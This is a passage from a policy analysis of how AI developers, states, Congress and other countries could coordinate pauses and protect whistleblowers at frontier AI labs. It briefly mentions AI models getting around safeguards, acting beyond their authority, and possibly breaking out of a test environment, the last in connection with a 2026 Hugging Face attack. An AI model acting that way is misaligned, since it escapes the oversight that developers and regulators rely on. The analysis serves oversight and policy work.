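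Other developers will get some information from the yearly summaries. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. New York's first is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. These summaries combine incidents and omit names. Competitors might therefore learn of a February incident only the following January, without enough detail to test their own models.

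New York has the best basis for something faster. Its office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", and may consider the need to coordinate with "other entities" when deciding whether to do so. It can also write rules on further reporting, and the law lists "sharing plans and protocols" as a possible subject. The office could try to use this power to require each large developer to file a plan for warning the others, although a company might argue in court that the phrase does not cover such plans.

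New York also requires every large developer to register three named contacts for official inquiries, and Illinois has copied the rule. A private scheme would have to build such a list itself. The contacts may be lawyers with no authority to start a test, so the office should ask for someone who has that authority.

The EU's powers come closest to what a coordinated pause needs. Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information but preserves the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model, and require it to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. After one company's report, the Commission could test other companies' similar models without revealing which company had reported. But the Act does not oblige the Commission to do any of this,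 and no article expressly lets it stop a training run.

In their present form, then, the state laws can tell an official that something has gone wrong at one company, but they do not provide the step in which a regulator alerts the others. Alaga and Schuett's legal version of coordinated pausing depends on that step. A state could add it with four changes:

1. Treat a confirmed test result as reportable if it crosses a danger threshold in the developer's published framework. Large developers already have to publish such thresholds, or will by 2028.
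2. Start the clock when anyone responsible for safety learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief.
3. Require the authority to send a notice, without the reporting company's name, to the registered contacts at other large developers within two days.
4. Protect that notice from public records requests, and state that sharing it does not waive the protection.

A developer could avoid reporting under the first change by setting its thresholds high. The third change would need expert staff. California's reports go to an agency that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Neither agency is an obvious choice for judging whether a cyberattack evaluation was sound. O'Brien and colleagues' estimate for a national office suggests that the cost of expert staff would be modest.

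### The bills in Congress

No federal law yet requires AI developers to report dangerous findings. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees.

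Because the bill names dangerous capabilities, it could cover a test result that has harmed nobody, which the state laws do not. Its scope would depend on the Commerce Department, which would decide which models it covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. A grave finding could reach Congress nine days after the developer discovered it. However, the bill's announced recipients do not include other developers, and members of Congress cannot test the model themselves. The deadline would also run from when developers "discover" a finding, which would repeat California's problem unless the final text defined the word.

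The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on July 23, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would set national rules, varying with a developer's size, on transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform standards instead of differing state laws. A month later, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

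By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report on what the new version would do:

- It would override only those state laws that are less strict. New York's 72-hour deadline could survive alongside a longer federal one.
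- It would expand the reporting of safety incidents.
- It would require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with few people taking part.

The last item bears directly on pause commitments because Anthropic's firmest promises to delay depend partly on whether its competitors are close to automating AI research. Disclosures on the subject would give Anthropic more than guesswork to rely on, but only if competing developers could read them as well as officials.

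Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The next House will have a Democratic majority of at least 259 to 173, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version relative to Obernolte's. Moran has become a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, its members plan to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what happened. That could help Congress react sooner, but a company that wants to keep an incident secret has no duty to answer the caucus's questions.

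### California's order N-9-26

California may strengthen its own law first. On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom issued order N-9-26, which directs state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems, with proposals due by November 16. The order creates no new duties for companies. Anthropic replied on October 15 and OpenAI on October 20, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* on the Russian technology site iXBT.

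Both companies support wider incident reporting that would include cases where a model gets around its safeguards or acts beyond its authority. Such a rule would cover many near misses that now fall outside SB 53 because nobody died or was injured. It might not cover capability test results, because in those tests the model does what the testers ask.

Their proposals for stopping a dangerous system differ:

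| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the system | A court, at the attorney general's request, once an independent evaluation has confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm | The developer, computing provider or business customer that controls the operation in question |
| What stops | Deployment, internal use or further development, temporarily | Whatever the danger requires: a training run, one agent, its access to tools or networks, or a whole service |
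| How outsiders check | Independent evaluators with access to the strongest models and internal information, paid from a fund that the state manages | Yearly audits of compliance, and separate technical assessments when serious risks arise in training, testing or internal use |

Anthropic also wants companies to publish risk reports at least every six months. The reports would cover models used only inside a company if those models are much more capable than its public ones. Anthropic already publishes risk reports on a similar schedule, so the rule would mostly bind its competitors.

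Anthropic's plan gives an outsider the power to enforce a pause. A court order would also avoid the antitrust problem, but it would bind only the company in the case. To stop similar work at five companies, the attorney general would need evidence about all five, which California's reporting law does not provide. A court case also takes time, even when the judge treats it as urgent.

OpenAI's plan could work faster, since the company running a system can shut it down at once. It would require developers to build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. But the developer would normally be the first to judge whether the threat was serious enough. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by iXBT, argues that independent overseers should therefore examine a developer's failures to act as well as the measures it takes. OpenAI also concedes that a developer cannot always switch off copies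 of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

As iXBT describes them, neither proposal has the state warn other developers. The agencies could easily add that to their recommendations, since the state would already have the reports.

### Warnings between countries

A pause by American companies may achieve little if a Chinese developer is training a similar model and never hears of the danger. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November.

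Until Congress acts, the US federal government depends on companies that volunteer information and on states that choose to forward their reports. An American developer could find a dangerous capability and comply with every state law without the federal government learning anything it could pass on to the Chinese government.

The closest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the explosion until April 28, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. The convention requires a country to give notice "forthwith" of an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country must notify the International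 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and the country must send further details as they become available. Each country names a contact point in advance.

An AI reporting channel could borrow several of the nuclear convention's rules. The duty to report begins when a release of radioactive material is likely, so a government cannot wait for casualties. It must notify the countries that may be affected, whereas the American state laws send reports only to officials at home. The convention also specifies what a notice must contain, so governments don't have to negotiate this in an emergency.

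Other parts of the nuclear convention would be harder to copy. Radiation drifts across borders, and neighbours can measure it, so a country that hides an accident expects to be caught. No instrument can detect an AI model's test results from another country. A reactor accident also gives a country no military advantage, but a model that can attack computer networks might, so its government could prefer to keep such a finding secret or to use the model first. The convention allows similar secrecy, since it lets each country choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

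Another nuclear scheme may be the better model for a coordinated pause. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a system through which countries report unusual events at their power plants, so that operators of similar reactors elsewhere can check for the same fault. The convention, by contrast, warns people whom radiation from an accident could reach. A US–China channel could carry both urgent warnings when an AI system has escaped or attacked something across a border and slower technical notices when a test reveals a capability that the other country's developers should look for.

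## Setting up a channel for staff inside the company

Suppose an engineer learns that her managers have restarted a training run before finishing the safety tests that the company's framework requires. An internal reporting channel lets her tell someone at the company who can investigate and, if she is right, stop the run. The rules for such a channel usually appear in a whistleblowing policy.

### What California requires

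SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal reporting channel. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) explains that the process must be reasonable and let a "covered employee" report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith, even if mistakenly, that the information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53.

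The second ground covers many breaches of a pause commitment. Because large developers must follow their published frameworks, the engineer can report the early restart as a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the company had made its promise only in a blog post, she would have to argue that the run was dangerous.

The text of *SB 53* also regulates what happens after a report:

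- The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response.
- It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses.
- It must inform covered employees of their rights, either through a notice on permanent display or in writing every year.

A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer might not qualify if she only maintains training software, and a contractor would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility. SB 53 also doesn't specify who investigates or when the investigation must end, so a company could send monthly updates for a year saying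 that it was still investigating.

### From the report to the outcome

A company first has to choose between a channel for safety staff and one for everybody who might see a problem. A contractor in a data centre may notice before any safety researcher that a paused training run has restarted, and some people will speak up only after they have left the company. Opening the channel to all of them brings in more complaints about pay and difficult colleagues, which someone has to separate from the safety reports. If every report comes from the same two teams, other teams probably don't know about the channel or can't access it.

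The policy should name the pause commitment. Many whistleblowing policies deal with fraud and harassment, and an early restart may not look like either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, warned in a reply under its 2025 post *Call on AI Companies* that staff who reported a breach of a scaling policy might have no legal protection. It said they would need a company policy that covered such breaches and gave them rights they could enforce in court. SB 53 has since narrowed that gap in California. When a policy's scope is too vague, the company closes serious reports as "business decisions". A clear policy would list resuming work too early, skipping or altering an evaluation, and pressing staff to keep quiet about either.

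The company can take anonymous reports through its own form or one hosted by an outside supplier. An outside form that works on a personal device is easier to trust, and investigators can use it to send the reporter questions without learning her name. She could still be identified if only six people knew about the restart, so before interviewing anyone, the recipient should agree with her on which details to reveal. Small design mistakes can ruin trust in the channel. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a former insider says that managers automatically learned when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. An employee who fears her manager would avoid that training.

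The investigator has to be independent of the managers concerned and able to understand a training log. Company lawyers know the rules but represent the company, and the safety team, which can judge the evidence, may have approved the training run. A compliance officer who answers to the board could lead the case, borrow engineers from another project, and hire outside experts from a budget that management does not control. The clearest sign of failure is that the accused person closes the case. AIWI describes a less obvious sign, where the company moves the person who complained to another team and leaves the manager in place.

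Reports of an alleged breach of a pause commitment should go automatically to a named independent director within a day or two, because an executive who approved restarting training has an obvious reason not to pass them to the board. That director needs the power to halt the run during the investigation. Otherwise the company might finish training the model before anyone decides whether it was allowed to start.

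Ordinary whistleblowing deadlines are too slow for pause commitments. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives a company seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to give feedback. That may suit a bribery case, but a training run can end within three months. For reports about pause commitments, the company could aim to decide within 24 hours whether to halt the run, reach a preliminary finding within a week and give the reporter an outcome within 30 days. Investigators should tell the reporter what they checked as well as what they concluded, so that she can point out anything they missed. Repeat reports of the same problem suggest that the feedback was unconvincing.

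The company should record each report, who handled it, and what they decided and why. It should also preserve any logs the report concerns. The total number of reports is useful too, though a low number is not necessarily a good sign. A 2020 George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies and found that firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both welcome reports and break fewer rules. Still, a developer with thousands of staff and no reports in a year should suspect that its channel doesn't work.

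### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle a breach

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a 13-page document published in January, replaced a three-page version from October 2024. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and others who work for the company. They can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the compliance team manages. Reportable concerns listed in the policy include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's pause clause.

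The company treats a report as either "misconduct" or an "AI safety concern", and the difference matters a great deal to the engineer:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant example | Intentional violation of an AI safety policy | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
| What OpenAI does | Checks for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a law or policy | Asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
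| Deadlines | Aims to acknowledge the report within two business days; normally gives an update within 30 days | None stated |
| Who may hear of it | Managers and, in serious cases, the board's audit committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee |

OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. The engineer's report counts as misconduct only if her managers broke the framework deliberately, and she may need an investigation to find that out. If the report is treated as a safety concern instead, the compliance team could conclude that the right managers made the decision, when her complaint is that they had no authority to make it. OpenAI could solve this by investigating every alleged breach of the Preparedness Framework as possible misconduct.

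AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, and found that it at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. But the policy does not promise the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or yearly notice that SB 53 calls for. Nor does it promise a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but staff could not tell from reading the policy. The policy also gives staff no way to appeal or to take a case directly to the board's safety committee.

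Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower document, its policy on noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the document leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. The noncompliance policy would clearly cover the engineer's report. She could file anonymously through NAVEX, an outside supplier, and the report would go to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the scaling policy. A report about that officer goes to Anthropic's president instead.

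This route is simple, but it depends on the reporter knowing whom to accuse. The responsible scaling officer would probably have had a say in any decision to let a run continue under the policy. If the engineer does not know that, she sends her complaint to someone who helped make the decision. The president is also an executive, so neither recipient is independent of management. Anthropic does promise to check how well the policy works through monitoring and internal and external reviews, and AIWI calls this promise a first among frontier developers.

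The wording of the pause commitment limits what employees can report through either channel. Because Anthropic has discretion over most pauses, an employee who thinks it should have paused will often be reporting a disagreement rather than a breach.

### Which companies have published their policies

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025, with more than 30 organisations and scholars, to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. It rated six companies at three levels:

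- At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy, with a general promise not to retaliate and contact details.
- At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who and what it covers, how investigations work, how long they take and what protection staff have.
- At Level 2, it publishes evidence of how the channel performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and whether staff trust it.

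All six reached Level 0. Only OpenAI reached Level 1, so five of the six had not published a policy, and none reached Level 2. The rating measures transparency and not quality, as AIWI itself stresses. A company could reach Level 1 with a weak policy, or have an excellent one that nobody outside can read. Some companies did not welcome the attention. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one, which he declined to name, had sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

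Anthropic had published a partial policy by December 2025, leaving four of the five companies without a published one. Some of the others have described their policies in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The table shows what the companies had published around the start of 2026, along with their answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

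| Company | What it had published | What it told the institute in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, revised January 2026 | Covers breaches of its safety framework; staff can report to a board member |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy only | Also covers misleading statements to regulators or evaluators; protects former employees |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct, but not its internal whistleblowing policies | Covers breaches of its safety framework; gives an outcome within 90 days, and staff may go to regulators if it misses a deadline |
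| xAI | Nothing | Covers only violations of the law; staff can report to managers, lawyers, HR or the authorities, but the board is not listed; has no deadlines |
| Meta | Nothing | Gave no answers |
| Mistral | Nothing | Not surveyed |

All four companies that answered reported, by ticking boxes, that their investigators could look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI also ticked the box for reporting to a board member, but its new policy does not list a director among the recipients of safety concerns. Outsiders have no policy to compare with the answers from Google DeepMind and xAI. xAI's scope is broader than it looks, because a breach of its published framework can now violate California law.

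No rule reviewed here requires the remaining companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. SB 53 requires a channel but not a public policy. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice gives publication as an example of a healthy risk culture but does not require it.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

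The only direct evidence is limited and comes from AIWI's interviews and survey of current and former insiders. AIWI reports that a large share of the people it interviewed did not know about or did not understand their company's internal system, but it gives neither a sample size nor a percentage. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may also trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

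Their comments do show what a company should ask about. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using it, so a policy that forbids dismissal would not reassure that person.

Each developer could get better evidence by having an outside firm survey all its staff anonymously every year. The firm should ask employees whether they could find the channel, whether they would use it to report a breach of the pause commitment, and what they think would happen if they did. If 90% could find it but only 30% would use it, more training would not help. The developer should also publish the response rate, because the most worried employees may not reply.

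Events can quickly change how willing staff are to speak openly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Staff who cannot see the evidence have to decide which account to believe.

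### Whether staff should have to report internally first

Speed is the best reason to start inside the company. A director with the right authority can halt a training run the same day, while a regulator would first have to understand what the run is. OpenAI argues that people need a lot of context to judge a safety concern, which is often true of an ambiguous test result. An internal report also keeps dangerous technical details among people who already know them. Most employees seem to prefer this route. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards for tips about financial wrongdoing, and AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about three-quarters of the people rewarded had first tried to raise the matter internally.

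However, internal reporters also account for 95% of documented retaliation cases, according to a figure that AIWI attributes to the SEC. This is their share of the cases, not the percentage of internal reporters who face retaliation. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about 75% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky. The higher figure suggests that the internal route is riskier, perhaps because an employer always learns of an internal report but may never learn of a confidential report to a regulator. The comparison is rough because people who receive rewards are not typical of everyone who reports.

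The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. Requiring staff to report internally first would be particularly risky for a pause commitment. The company's leaders would probably make the decision to break the commitment, so an internal report could alert them and give them time to change the records or finish the training run.

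A company should therefore encourage internal reports without making them a condition for reporting to an outside authority. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, staff may contact an outside authority at any time without informing the company. The engineer could then report the restart to a director in the morning and call the attorney general that evening if the run was still going.

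## Protecting staff who report outside the company

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. A former employee who knew that OpenAI had skipped a safety test would have had to choose between saying so in public and keeping her equity.

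*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently resigned from OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from these agreements and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo owed this outcome to publicity, since the law had offered him very little protection.

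### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
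2. Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee judge for herself when the other routes have failed. Her disclosure could also reveal dangerous technical details. The signatories conceded part of this, agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one.

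### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

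Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The timing fits retaliation, but a company can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained. OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle the question, and she might have to sue to get them.

Her legal position would also depend on what she reported. A product can harm children without creating a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law.

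OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the two sides gave different reasons. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said it had dismissed him for leaking information and that his security concerns played no part. He said the leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after removing the sensitive parts.

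### Dangers that break no law

American private-sector workers have no general federal whistleblower law. Congress has passed separate laws for different kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal. After the energy company Enron collapsed, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Most of these laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and an AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. The Right to Warn letter, as quoted by the Institute for Law and AI, made this complaint: "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

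Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that the model might break out of its test environment, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because she could not have named a law that the company had broken.

The usual solution is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public as well as reports of illegality. Congress has used that standard for federal employees for decades. Courts applying it consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, who headed the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. Her agency dismissed her the following year. She won under this standard, and a federal board ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

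Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. But a speculative danger does not qualify. An evaluator who reports that a model can already break into hospital networks can cite a measurement, but a colleague who fears that next year's model will be uncontrollable has only a forecast, which a court might consider too remote.

The gap matters less for pause commitments than for AI risk in general, because an employee can report a breach of a published safety framework as a violation of SB 53. She loses that option if the company kept discretion over whether to pause, as Anthropic does in most cases.

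### Four laws and a bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, would be the first federal law written to protect AI workers. The table compares it with two California laws, New York's general whistleblower law and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law. The entries for the federal bill draw on *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes the bill and suggests amendments.

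| | SB 53 | California Labor Code 1102.5 | New York Labor Law 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees in any job | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Current, former and prospective workers; contractors and their staff; volunteers; people who help a reporter | Current and former employees; independent contractors |
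| What they may report | A violation of SB 53; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A violation of federal, state or local law | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | A violation of federal law involving AI; a security weakness; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
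| To whom | California's attorney general; a federal authority; certain people inside the company | Any government agency; certain people inside the company | A supervisor; a public body, normally after trying to tell the employer | The company; a national authority or EU body; the public, under conditions | The US attorney general; regulators; law enforcement; Congress; certain people inside the company |
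| Proof | Employee shows the report contributed to the punishment; employer must then prove it would have acted anyway | Same as SB 53 | Employee proves retaliation; employer can show other grounds | Employee shows a report and a later harm; employer must prove other grounds | Employee shows the report contributed; the burden then shifts to the employer |
| Remedies | Lawyers' fees; an early court order against retaliation | Damages; lawyers' fees; penalty of up to $10,000 per violation | Reinstatement; lost pay; lawyers' fees; penalty of up to $10,000; punitive damages in the worst cases | Interim relief and full compensation, under national law | Reinstatement; double back pay with interest; compensation, including legal costs |

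The rules on proof often decide the case, because employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report. Suppose an evaluator contacts the attorney general on March 1, and her company dismisses her on March 20, saying she broke its expenses policy. Under California law, she only needs to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, for example with a message in which her manager calls her disloyal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If it has only warned other staff for the same breach, it will probably lose.

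The Whistleblower Directive protects the widest range of people, and it has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange encrypted messages with officials. But the directive works through the employment laws of member states. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a useful report, but if she were fired for it, she would have little hope of using French or Irish law to get her job back.

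Under the federal bill, a worker would first complain to the US Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and a jury, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. She would have six years from the retaliation to file, or three years from learning the relevant facts, whichever is later, with an absolute limit of ten years. Companies could not use a contract signed beforehand to force her into private arbitration.

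### Where the federal bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025 with senators from both parties, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*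 (2026).

The defence bill is also delayed. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats held up the Senate version over military spending and the conflict with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no final votes before December, and Lau and colleagues described the contents as still under negotiation on December 1. The amendment will become law only if the negotiators keep it and both chambers pass the bill.

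If that fails, Grassley's own bill will lapse in early January, and he will no longer be in the majority party. Three of its original sponsors, Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, are Democrats who could reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, contains whistleblower protections. It would also freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the freeze suspended SB 53, California staff could gain a federal right to report, but it would no longer be illegal for developers to violate their own safety frameworks. In Utah, a bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

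### Criticism of SB 53's coverage

Critics object that SB 53 protects only safety staff and covers too few kinds of report. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill because it would protect more workers and more kinds of disclosure while respecting employers' legitimate interests. Sayidali and colleagues object to SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk, which would exclude a warning that a model could cause $300 million of damage.

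These criticisms are fair, but Labor Code 1102.5 makes up for much of SB 53's narrowness. It covers every employee in the state and protects reports that the employer has violated a state statute, including SB 53. A software engineer with no safety duties is therefore protected if she tells the attorney general that her company has broken its published framework, even though she isn't a "covered employee" under SB 53. She would not be protected if she reported a danger that broke no law. A contractor would normally lack protection in both cases, unless a court decided that she was really an employee.

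A wider law is clearly possible, since New York protects workers in general when they report a danger. A legislator could defend covering only safety staff, though, by arguing that they are best able to recognise a catastrophic risk.

### Gaps in the federal proposals

#### Agreements that discourage people from speaking

The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues object that this protection comes too late for a researcher who is still deciding whether to report and may not know her agreement is unenforceable. They cite a March report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that broad agreements discourage reporting for this reason.

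Protections for staff who report outside the company would borrow from the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that restricts such reports, even if nobody has tried to make one. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already contains a similar ban for the employees it covers.

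Under such a rule, companies could still use confidentiality agreements to protect valuable research, as long as the agreements clearly allowed reports to the authorities. It is less clear who would enforce the rule. The SEC has investigators who look for illegal agreements, whereas Grassley's bill contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues suggest penalties of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $100 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

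#### Outside evaluators

OpenAI's embedded assessments rely on people from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, who are not OpenAI's employees and in many cases are not its paid contractors either. These evaluators could discover that a developer had published only its good results, or had designed a test to make a model look weaker than it is. Gitau and colleagues read the federal bill as not protecting them from the developer. Although the developer cannot dismiss them, it can cut off their access, which may end their work just as effectively.

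Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to gaps in who Sarbanes-Oxley originally protected. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 or so whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also protected contractors' employees.

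Sayidali and colleagues accept that a developer must be able to remove an evaluator who breaks security rules, but they object to a company using that power because a researcher has found something inconvenient. A developer that expected lawsuits might admit fewer evaluators, so protection works best when a law or a firm commitment already requires the developer to let them in. Sayidali and colleagues praise the defence-bill amendment for covering contractors, although Grassley's original bill also covers independent contractors.

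#### Equity

Much of an AI researcher's pay is in shares that she cannot sell on a stock exchange. She may have to wait for the company to organise a sale, called a tender offer, and the company can decide who takes part. The federal bill provides for double back pay, but a court might not treat lost shares as pay, or might find their value too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues would add one sentence to the bill that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation.

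The term "compensatory damages" in the current text may be broad enough to include shares, but an employee would have to risk her savings to find out. The problem should shrink as developers list on the stock market, because former staff could then sell vested shares without the company's help. Unvested shares would still give the company leverage over people who wanted to stay.

#### Other weaknesses in the wording

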